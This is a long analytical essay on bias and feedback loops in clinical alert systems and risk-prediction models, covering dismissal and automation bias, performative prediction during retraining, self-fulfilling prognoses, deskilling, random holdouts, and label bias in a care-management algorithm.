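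Viswanadham and colleagues tried to estimate how much these differences in exposure changed what clinicians did. Their model produced an odds ratio of about 10²⁸ for social-circumstance alerts, which cannot be a real effect, and they acknowledge that the model may be unstable. Using the same model, they estimated that clinicians were about 6% less likely to act on alerts about women than about men. I would be cautious about this estimate. The model also compares broad categories of alert rather than individual alerts, so women may have received less useful alerts.

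A difference between alerts can easily look like a difference between patients, as evidence from New Zealand shows. *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice* (Leitch, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,611 alerts at 66 practices, covering ten drug risks such as the diabetes drug metformin in a patient with failing kidneys. Clinicians acted on 54.9% of alerts about men and 45.6% of those about women, and the gap remained after adjustment for age, ethnicity, deprivation and illness (odds ratio 0.76, 95% CI 0.59 to 0.96).

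Leitch and colleagues did not adjust for the type of alert. Two of the ten types concern valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm an unborn child, and appear only for female patients aged 10 to 59. Clinicians acted on 111 of these 341 alerts, perhaps because changing a drug that controls someone's seizures is a hard decision. Excluding the valproate alerts raises the rate for women to 52.3% and shrinks the gap from 9.3 percentage points to 2.5.

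The same study found no significant difference by ethnicity, but it was too small to rule one out. Clinicians acted on 49% of alerts about European patients, while the confidence interval for the rate among Māori patients ran from about 38% to 54%. The rate differed little by deprivation, at 51% in the least deprived areas and 52% in the most deprived.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Acceptance did not differ significantly by race, but only two of the warnings were about Black patients, so this result provides almost no information. Clinicians accepted 64% of the warnings about women and 60% of those about men. This difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the New York and New Zealand results.

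Viswanadham and colleagues could not analyse insurance because it was missing for 62.5% of the New York data. Differences in how ill patients are can also produce a gap in override rates between groups. In the Korean emergency department that Yoo and colleagues studied, doctors overrode more alerts for the least ill patients, so a group that comes in with milder complaints would have a higher override rate even if doctors paid no attention to which group a patient belonged to.

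### What equal override rates can hide

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 alerts about each of two groups, and staff override 82% of them in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alerts followed | 160 | 50 |
| False alerts followed | 20 | 130 |
| Override rate | 82% | 82% |
| Share of correct alerts dismissed | 20% | 50% |

An audit of override rates would find no problem in this example, even though staff dismiss half of group B's correct alerts and send 130 of its patients for unnecessary checks. Clinicians who judged every alert correctly would override 80% of group A's alerts and 90% of group B's. Equal override rates are therefore a sign of error when alerts are less reliable for one group, and unequal rates may be correct.

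The Birmingham figures don't rule out large differences between the groups in how often staff followed correct alerts. If a tenth of the alerts were correct, staff could have followed all of the correct ones in one group and none in the other, and still have overridden about 82% of alerts in each.

### Why drug alerts say little about risk scores

Most of this evidence comes from alerts that follow written rules. For example, an alert appears whenever a patient takes metformin and her kidney function is below the limit, whatever group she belongs to. Rules can still work worse for some patients, such as those with incomplete records, but not because a group was scarce in the training data. Without such a gap in accuracy for clinicians to notice, we would not expect dismissal bias to develop.

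A doctor can check a drug alert against the chart in seconds, so she has little need to rely on the alert's past accuracy. With a sepsis score, it may take a day to become clear whether the score was right, and until then its past record is one of the few things she can go on. Learned distrust should therefore matter more for risk scores than for drug alerts.

If prejudice made clinicians generally pay less attention to prompts about Black patients, the rule-based studies in Birmingham and New York should show it, but the differences in their data are very small.

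### Evidence from machine-learning warnings

The CONCERN early-warning system estimates patients' risk of deterioration from how nurses document them. Worried nurses tend to record more than they have to, and the model detects this pattern. Staff see a green, yellow or red icon beside each name on their patient list and can double-click it for details. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals to show the icon or not (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*).

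The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. At any given time, the risk of dying was about 36% lower on units with the icon (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% CI 0.532 to 0.778). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which suggests staff were acting on the warnings.

In *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Lee, Cato and colleagues examined whether patients had benefited equally from the system. The rates at which staff opened its detail screen did not differ significantly by patients' sex, race, ethnicity or main language. This is limited evidence about dismissal, because a nurse can see a red icon and go to the bedside without opening the screen, or open the screen and do nothing.

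The mortality results are more informative, because if staff had been ignoring correct warnings about one group, the system should have saved fewer lives in that group. Lee and colleagues found a consistent benefit across most groups, and a larger one for patients whose main language was not English (hazard ratio 0.419, 95% CI 0.287 to 0.610). Perhaps patients who struggle to tell staff that they feel worse gain most from a system that passes on a nurse's concern. That explanation is untested, and the finding itself needs to be replicated because it is one of several subgroup results.

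CONCERN may not be typical. Its icon doesn't interrupt staff, so false warnings cause little disruption and give them less reason to stop looking at it. The model also depends on what nurses write down, and if they document less about some patients, it may miss those patients, leaving no alert to dismiss. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists how such variation affects equitable use as a question for the project's current research.

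Differences by patient age most closely match the pattern that dismissal bias predicts. With TREWS, the sepsis system at Johns Hopkins, clinicians were more likely to evaluate an alert in time if the patient was over 70, and more likely to dismiss a correct one if the patient was younger. Sepsis is less common in younger patients, so alerts about them may well be wrong more often. But a doctor who has never thought about the system's track record would also find sepsis less plausible in a 30-year-old. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the same doctor dismisses more alerts about younger patients after a run of false ones.

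Large health systems probably have enough data to test for dismissal bias directly. If staff respond to 80% of correct alerts about one group and 60% about another, researchers would need about 80 correct alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the rates were 80% and 75%, they would need about 1,100 in each group, which would take some 27,000 patients in a group like group B of the first example. TREWS correctly flagged about 8,000 patients with sepsis in two years, which would be enough to compare its larger patient groups but probably not its smallest.

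## How decisions feed back into models and into clinicians' beliefs

As patients, tests and treatments change, hospitals retrain their models on their own records. Once a model is in use, those records partly reflect its effects. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. In medicine, a prediction of death may make death less likely if it prompts treatment, or more likely if it leads clinicians to withdraw treatment.

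*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes loops in which a model's training data depend on decisions made with its earlier predictions from loops in which those decisions also change the outcome. Four versions matter in clinical work:

| Loop | Clinical example | What the next model learns |
|---|---|---|
| The model retrains on decisions it caused | A false sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the record then counts the patient as septic | The alert was right |
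| Treatment succeeds | Intensive hospital care saves pneumonia patients who also have asthma | Asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous |
| The prognosis fulfils itself | A model wrongly predicts death, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies | The prediction was right |
| Only tested or treated patients have a recorded outcome | Doctors rarely test patients who lack the typical symptom | The disease rarely occurs without that symptom |

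The problem in the sepsis example can arise wherever sepsis is defined by what clinicians ordered, as in Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's second model. An alert can prompt those orders for a patient who has no infection, and the patient may then be counted as having sepsis.

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a real model built to find pneumonia patients with a low risk of death who could safely stay at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively and well. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder form of the problem. Its developers did not account for some patients starting statins during follow-up, so a low score may partly reflect later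 treatment. A model already in use adds to this effect. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues) shows that replacing a score that already drives treatment leads to miscalibration, meaning that the predicted risks no longer match the observed ones.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that "somehow brings about its own truth". Such predictions are hard to detect in a hospital. If a patient who is predicted to die receives palliative care instead of treatment and then dies, the prediction looks correct, and nobody can observe what would have happened with treatment.

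Missing outcomes can produce a feedback loop even without software. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases shape what doctors know about a disease, which then shapes whom they diagnose. Suppose 200 people have a disease and half of them have a rash. Doctors test 90% of those with the rash and 30% of those without, so they diagnose 90 people with a rash and 30 without, and 75% of known cases have a rash. If doctors conclude that the rash is typical and test only 20% of patients without it, the figure rises to 82%. Every recorded diagnosis is correct, but the records overstate how common the rash is, because only half of the people with the disease have it.

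### A model that learns from its own advice

Suppose 20% of a patient group needs a specialist referral, and a model trained on past referrals recommends one for only 12%. Clinicians follow the model in a share *a* of cases. In the rest they judge for themselves and find the true rate. The referral rate in the next training data is then:

*a* × 12% + (1 − *a*) × 20%

If the new model reproduces that rate exactly, the rate replaces the 12% in the formula for the next retraining. Each retraining then multiplies the gap between the model's rate and the true rate by *a*. At *a* = 1, the gap stays at 8 percentage points. At *a* = 0.9, it shrinks to 7.2 points after one retraining and 4.7 after five. At *a* = 0.5, it shrinks to 0.25 points after five.

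So far the loop only preserves an old error. It makes the error worse if each model also loses something in training, for example because the group is small and its cases are hard to learn. Suppose each new model recommends referral for a tenth fewer patients than its training data would justify:

| Share of cases in which clinicians follow the model | Gap after five retrainings, no loss | Model's rate after five retrainings, a tenth lost each time | Where that rate eventually settles |
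|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 points | 7.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 4.7 points | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.25 points | 16.3% | 16.4% |

With these figures, the model's rate falls below its original 12% whenever clinicians follow it in more than five out of six cases. Automation bias therefore drives the feedback loop, specifically when clinicians accept the model's failure to flag a patient who needs a referral. A hospital's override rate for alerts does not measure how often this happens.

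The formula assumes that clinicians' independent judgements are right on average. If they would refer only 16% of the group without the model, retraining brings the model to 16% at best. The formula also assumes that the hospital retrains only on its newest data. If the old data caused the error, keeping them slows the correction. At *a* = 0.5, if each model is trained on all the data so far, in equal batches, the gap after five retrainings is 3.6 points instead of 0.25.

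### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining stops changing a model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of patients and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average error of any model on the data its use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no model has a lower average error when each is evaluated on the data its own use would produce.

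Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. If any of these three conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Their example of a biased coin can be adapted to medicine. Suppose that, without a model, 70% of a high-risk group of patients would die and 30% of a low-risk group. Suppose also that acting on a prediction pushes a group's death rate away from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. The first model predicts 70% for the high-risk group, and 74% die. The next model, trained on those outcomes, predicts 74%, and 74.8% die. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75% and matches the death rate, but five more of every 100 patients in this group die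 than would have without a model.

The optimal model in this example is worse for the high-risk group. It predicts that 83% of them will die, and about 77% do. Despite this overestimate, its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. Low prediction error is therefore a poor goal for a model that can influence whether patients live.

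A treatment threshold can easily violate the third condition. Suppose some patients have a 30% risk of death without treatment and 10% with it, and the hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, so these patients get treatment and 10% die. A model trained on those records predicts 10%, so the hospital stops treating them and 30% die. The model after that predicts 30% again. If the hospital retrains only on recent data, it will alternate between treating these patients and leaving them untreated.

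### A harmful model can look better after deployment

A model can cause this kind of harm without being retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helps most.

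Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients in each group:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survive six months, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Survive six months, fast-growing | 50 | 30 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model becomes better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who die, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the deployment had gone well.

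Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a harmful model's AUC can rise after deployment whenever a hospital replaces a uniform policy, such as treating everyone, with one that depends on the model. In numerical experiments with ordinary-sized treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. A helpful model's AUC can also fall. If nobody used to receive a preventive drug and the hospital now gives it to high-risk patients, the drug brings their risk closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. The hospital might then withdraw the model, even though its AUC fell because patients benefited from its use.

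Calibration is more revealing than AUC in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive but only 30% do. However, good calibration does not show that a model is useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients to whom the change makes no difference.

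These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes/no characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real policies are more complicated, so a hospital could not reliably use a rise or fall in a model's AUC to tell whether the model was causing harm. The proofs do show that monitoring accuracy is not enough, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the FDA and its European counterpart focus their monitoring guidance mostly on predictive performance.

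### Simulations with hospital records

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the palliative-care loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They trained models to predict death and set the threshold so that 20% of survivors were wrongly flagged. They changed a patient's outcome from survival to death whenever a simulated clinician trusted a wrong prediction of death, then retrained the model on the altered data and repeated the process.

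When clinicians trusted every prediction, the share of survivors wrongly flagged rose with each update. The AUC of a logistic regression model hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but the altered deaths lowered the threshold into the healthier part of the ranking. The share rose considerably more slowly when clinicians trusted the model less.

In the simulation, a random-forest model trained once on the earliest data did better than one retrained every year on altered outcomes, although yearly retraining was best when nobody altered the outcomes. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst strategies. A later review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), draws the same lesson and favours retraining on the full historical record. That advice suits a hospital whose early data are sound, as they were in the simulation, but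 it slows the correction in the referral example, where the early data were already biased.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would have died anyway, and a model that wrongly flags 20% of the 900 survivors would cause another 180 deaths if clinicians trusted it completely. Mortality would rise from 10% to 28% in the first round, and intensive-care staff would surely notice. A feedback loop could go unnoticed only if it were much weaker or affected a less conspicuous outcome than death.

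*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, examined what makes the problem better or worse, again mostly assuming that every false alarm changes the outcome. When 20% of survivors were wrongly flagged, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they can fit the false labels more closely. At 10%, there was no clear difference. Standard techniques that stop a network from memorising its data helped a great deal.

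In that study, a model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, with half of those errors corrected at random, deteriorated less than a model with a higher threshold that wrongly flagged 10% and had no corrections. About the same number of errors reached the data at first, but raising the threshold removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some high-confidence ones. Clinicians who sometimes disagree with the model may therefore protect future training data more than a stricter threshold does.

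Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the feedback loop that arises when treatment prompted by a model succeeds. The study, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In the first scenario, doctors acted on some of a model's correct predictions of death and saved the patients, and the hospital then retrained the model on the new records. In the second, doctors prevented some deaths by acting on a model for acute kidney injury, and the hospital then built its first mortality model from records in which those deaths were missing. In the third, doctors used several models at once, and acting on one model's prediction changed the patient enough to invalidate another's.

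The published results, as given in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), are relative losses:

| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Running both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

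Specificity fell 39% after one retraining, from 0.44 to 0.27, with sensitivity held at 90%. The size of this loss is surprising because doctors prevented death in only 5% of the correctly flagged patients. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of the deaths, and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. If prevented deaths were the main cause of the loss, preventing ten times as many should have lowered specificity much more than it did.

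Part of the fall may also come from Vaid and colleagues' assumption that false reassurance leads to neglect. Their simulation changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, regardless of how many other deaths doctors prevented. Because these patients have low scores, continuing to catch 90% of deaths requires a threshold low enough to include some of them, and that threshold also flags many healthy patients. Prevented deaths also stayed in the data as survivals, so an alert that had saved a life could count as a false alarm, and some of the measured loss may therefore come from how the simulation counted outcomes.

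The kidney-injury scenario is more convincing because a small change in the data was enough to lower the new model's specificity. At the lowest setting, the earlier model prevented 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58, while its AUC barely changed.

### What researchers have observed in hospitals

All of these results come from mathematics or simulation. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reported that nobody had observed such feedback loops in healthcare, and none of the later studies described here observed one in a working hospital. The nearest real case that Adam and colleagues cite is the property website Zillow, where an analysis found that the site's price estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly overestimates.

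There is good evidence that clinicians adopt wrong advice and that hospitals define diseases by what clinicians ordered. But these steps form a feedback loop only if a hospital retrains its model on the affected records, and many hospitals don't retrain. Some, for example, kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model long after the second came out. An outdated model has its own problems, but it can't learn from errors that its advice introduced into the records.

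The lack of observed feedback loops is weak reassurance, though, because hospitals seldom keep the records needed to detect one. They would need to know which predictions staff saw and acted on, and what would have happened otherwise. A silent trial, in which a model runs without showing its output to anyone, cannot reveal a loop because the output doesn't affect any decisions.

### The loop inside the clinician

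Clinicians also learn from outcomes that their own decisions have shaped. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI's labels were false. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

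| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

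Physicians treated the two groups differently and went on believing that the drug worked better in one of them. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked. Neither the AI's perceived reliability nor physicians' general attitude to AI made a significant difference in the first experiment, and the second did not measure these factors.

The first experiment contains a self-fulfilling prophecy. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because physicians gave an effective drug to a smaller share of the second group. A physician who just counted recoveries would think the AI's labels were confirmed. To find the error, she would have to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group. Even then, with about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in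 the other, chance could easily produce a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction, so it is a little harsh to say that she ignored clear evidence.

That defence does not work for the second experiment. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not the physician gave them the drug, and the typical physician left about 25 patients untreated, enough to see that untreated patients recovered just as often. Physicians saw many patients take the drug and recover, and seem not to have considered how many would have recovered without it. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that some physicians rated the drug by the recovery rate among the patients they treated. This would explain why physicians believed a useless drug worked, but not why they rated it lower for the other group.

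Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. They recruited the physicians online, relied on them to report their own profession, and gave them no medical history or test results to compare with the label. The instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI, so physicians may reasonably have assumed that it worked. No group received the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments do not show that physicians defer to machines in particular. Even so, they show that feedback on every patient is not enough to correct a false label when the label determines who gets treated. In practice, clinicians usually get less feedback and get it later.

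### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also lose the ability to judge without the model. In the referral example, only their independent decisions move the model back towards the true rate. If their skill declines as they use the model, this correction weakens while they come to depend on the model more.

The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopy, and compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had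 each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who went without the software throughout, so other changes over those months could have contributed. The centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with AI, so doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have been less attentive on days without the software because they had become used to its prompts. Such inattention would harm patients just as much, but it might disappear quickly once doctors went back to working unaided, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to use the software or not, and then tested all of them without it, could separate these effects.

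### What breaks a loop

The first step is to record the model's output separately from the clinician's action. A useful log contains the score, whether anyone saw it, the clinician's own opinion and the action taken. Without these records, a hospital cannot tell a false alarm from an alert that prevented the harm it predicted.

But a log doesn't record what would have happened without the model. Vaid and colleagues tried adding a variable that marked the patients whose predictions staff had acted on, and separately tried removing those patients from the data. Neither fully restored the models' performance. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example of how a treatment variable can mislead. A heart-disease model from New Zealand predicts a five-year risk of 15% for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. Changing the entry for medication to "no" lowers the predicted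 risk to 11%. The prediction is higher with medication because people who take it tend to have had high blood pressure for years, a history the model lacks, and not because the drug raised her risk.

In both of their studies, Adam and colleagues got the best results from a cruder remedy, dropping every newly flagged patient before retraining. This removes most of the corrupted labels but also most of the informative cases. On the hypothetical ward where 10% of patients deteriorate, dropping the 150 flagged patients leaves 850, of whom only 40 (4.7%) deteriorate. A model trained on these patients alone would badly underestimate the risk.

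Independent labels are better where a hospital can get them. Reviewers who have not seen the model's output can judge a sample of charts, or the hospital can give a random sample of patients the same test whatever the model recommends. Mammography programmes with two readers sometimes produce such labels in routine work. In Germany, for example, often only one of the two radiologists used the AI. Independent labels can correct for a wrong or incomplete record, but not for cases where treatment, or its withdrawal, changed what happened to the patient.

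A random holdout deals with that problem. The hospital hides the model's output for a random share of patients, who receive usual care, and uses their records for retraining and evaluation. It should analyse these records separately. In the referral example with *a* = 1, a 5% holdout would show the true rate of 20% straight away. If the hospital mixed those patients in with the rest, the gap would still be 6.2 points after five retrainings.

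Holdouts have limits too. A doctor who has learned from the model, or lost skill by using it, treats holdout patients differently than she would have before the model arrived. Assigning whole wards or clinics to work with or without the model reduces this problem, and van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best way to test a model's safety is a trial that randomises which caregivers have access to it. A holdout also shows only what happens under usual care. It could not have shown what happens to pneumonia patients with asthma who stay at home, because doctors admit these patients under usual care.

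### The objection to holdouts

The ethical objection is that a hospital should not hide a useful warning about a patient to get better data. On the practical side, Adam and colleagues think clinicians would lose trust in a system that made random decisions, since it might treat two similar patients differently, and would not accept it.

The case for a holdout is strongest before anyone knows whether the model helps. Patients in the holdout get the care that everyone received until then, while the others are exposed to an unproven tool. The hospital also isn't randomising treatment, because doctors can still choose the treatment they think best. Without a holdout, the hospital could keep using a harmful model for years while the model's accuracy figures looked good.

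The case for a holdout weakens once a trial has shown a benefit. In the CONCERN trial, units without the early-warning icon served as a holdout, and their patients had a higher risk of dying. If a similar system reduced deaths from 3% to 2% at a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, a permanent 5% holdout would lead to about five more deaths a year, which is very hard to justify to maintain software.

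Hospitals with a proven model can instead randomise patients between the current version and its proposed replacement, so that everyone benefits from a model and the comparison still shows whether retraining made it worse. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see the prediction, for a random sample of patients, and excluding cases in which the prediction seems unreliable from the retraining data. Recording opinions takes clinicians a little time and withholds nothing from patients, but it shows only what clinicians would have decided without the prediction, not how patients would have fared.

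## How predictions steer care between patient groups

Rajkomar and colleagues define allocation discrepancy as a group getting disproportionately few positive predictions and so missing out on the resources that follow them. Whether a number is disproportionate depends on need, so the clearest test is to compare patients who need the resource equally and check whether the model flags a smaller share of them in one group than in another.

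### Few flags, low accuracy and low need

Ueda and colleagues' alternative test, a low positive predictive value (PPV), can point to the wrong group. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients need a place on a support programme:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| Flagged and in need | 60 | 70 | 36 |
| PPV | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| Share of patients in need who get a flag | 60% | 70% | 36% |

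Group B has the lowest PPV, but its patients in need are the most likely to be flagged. Its false flags waste places and may lead staff to distrust the true ones. Group C is the one that gets too few places, and its PPV is the highest because the model flags only its most obvious cases.

A model can also produce an allocation discrepancy even when it is no less accurate for the disadvantaged group, as in the length-of-stay example. One common cause is label bias, in which the label understates a group's need.

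Flag rates may also differ between groups because need differs. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) applied a lung-cancer risk model to participants in a large US screening trial. The model put 74% of Black participants above the recommended screening threshold, compared with 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants. These gaps arise mainly from differences in estimated risk, so they are not by themselves evidence of an allocation discrepancy.

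Sometimes it is hard to tell which explanation is right. A heart-failure score that informs decisions about intensive care gives Black patients a lower estimated risk of death, because fewer of them died in hospital in the data used to develop it. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in those data may have had unusually good access to cardiologists. If so, the score could be accurate for similar patients but too low at a hospital whose Black patients have had little specialist care.

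### From a flag to care

A flag helps only if somebody acts on it, and clinicians also find some patients without one. Among patients who need care, let *f* be the share the model flags, *a* the share of flagged patients for whom clinicians act, and *u* the share of unflagged patients for whom they act anyway. The share who receive care is then:

*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

Suppose the model flags 20% of the patients in need in one group and 10% in another, and clinicians give care to 80% of flagged and 5% of unflagged patients in both. In the first group, 16% receive care after a flag and 4% without one, or 20% in total. In the second group, the figures are 8% and 4.5%, or 12.5% in total. To close the gap, clinicians would have to give care to 13.3% of the second group's unflagged patients instead of 5%.

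When clinicians treat the two groups alike, the gap in care equals the gap in flag rates multiplied by (*a* − *u*), here 10 points × 0.75 = 7.5 points. The more closely care follows the flag, the more of the gap in flag rates carries over into care. If clinicians ignored the model, *a* would equal *u* and the gap in care would disappear, but the model would also provide no benefit.

Automation bias and dismissal bias change different terms. For the second group:

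| What clinicians do | Share of patients in need who receive care |
|---|---|
| Act on 80% of flagged and 5% of unflagged patients | 12.5% |
| Discount this group's flags and act on only 60% (dismissal bias) | 10.5% |
| Treat the lack of a flag as reassurance and find no unflagged patients (automation bias) | 8% |
| Act on every flag | 14.5% |

Even if clinicians followed the flags perfectly, this group would fall well short of the first group's 20%, because nine in ten of its patients in need have no flag. A one-point change in *u* therefore has nine times the effect of a one-point change in *a*. The formula covers only patients in need, so it leaves out another harm that automation bias can cause. Clinicians who follow false flags may give places to patients who don't need them, leaving fewer for those who do.

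A group can receive less than its share and still be better off than without the model. If clinicians used to find 10% of the patients in need in both groups, the second group has gained 2.5 points. But if the model flagged only 5% of the second group's patients in need, clinicians would find 8.75% of them, less than the original 10%, because they now search less carefully for need among unflagged patients.

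### The care-management algorithm

The best-documented discrepancy comes from programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so US health systems use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and later outcomes of one widely used commercial algorithm for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold the algorithm, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*.

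The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it gave their primary-care doctors background information and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

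Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, so it underestimated Black patients' needs.

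Ueda's definition would probably not cover this discrepancy. If need were defined as having at least four chronic conditions, for example, the PPV would probably have been higher for Black patients than for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated the programme without the bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

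A working replacement would probably change the share by less. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly. It also brought in only Black patients, although some White patients below the threshold were presumably sicker than some of those above it. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different label, the 3% of patients with the highest scores looked like this:

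| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. But the patients selected this way accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's spending, which matters because the programme exists partly to save money.

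Adding data to a cost model can make this kind of bias worse. Suppose two patients cost the same last year, but one lives beside a hospital and the other lives an hour away. If people near a hospital use more care for the same illness, the distant patient is probably sicker. Adding distance from the hospital to the model improves its cost forecasts but ranks the patient who is probably healthier above the other. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved a general version of this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose that, among patients who are alike on the model's other inputs, an extra input is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If that input enters the model linearly, leaving it out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome.

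### How far doctors corrected the score

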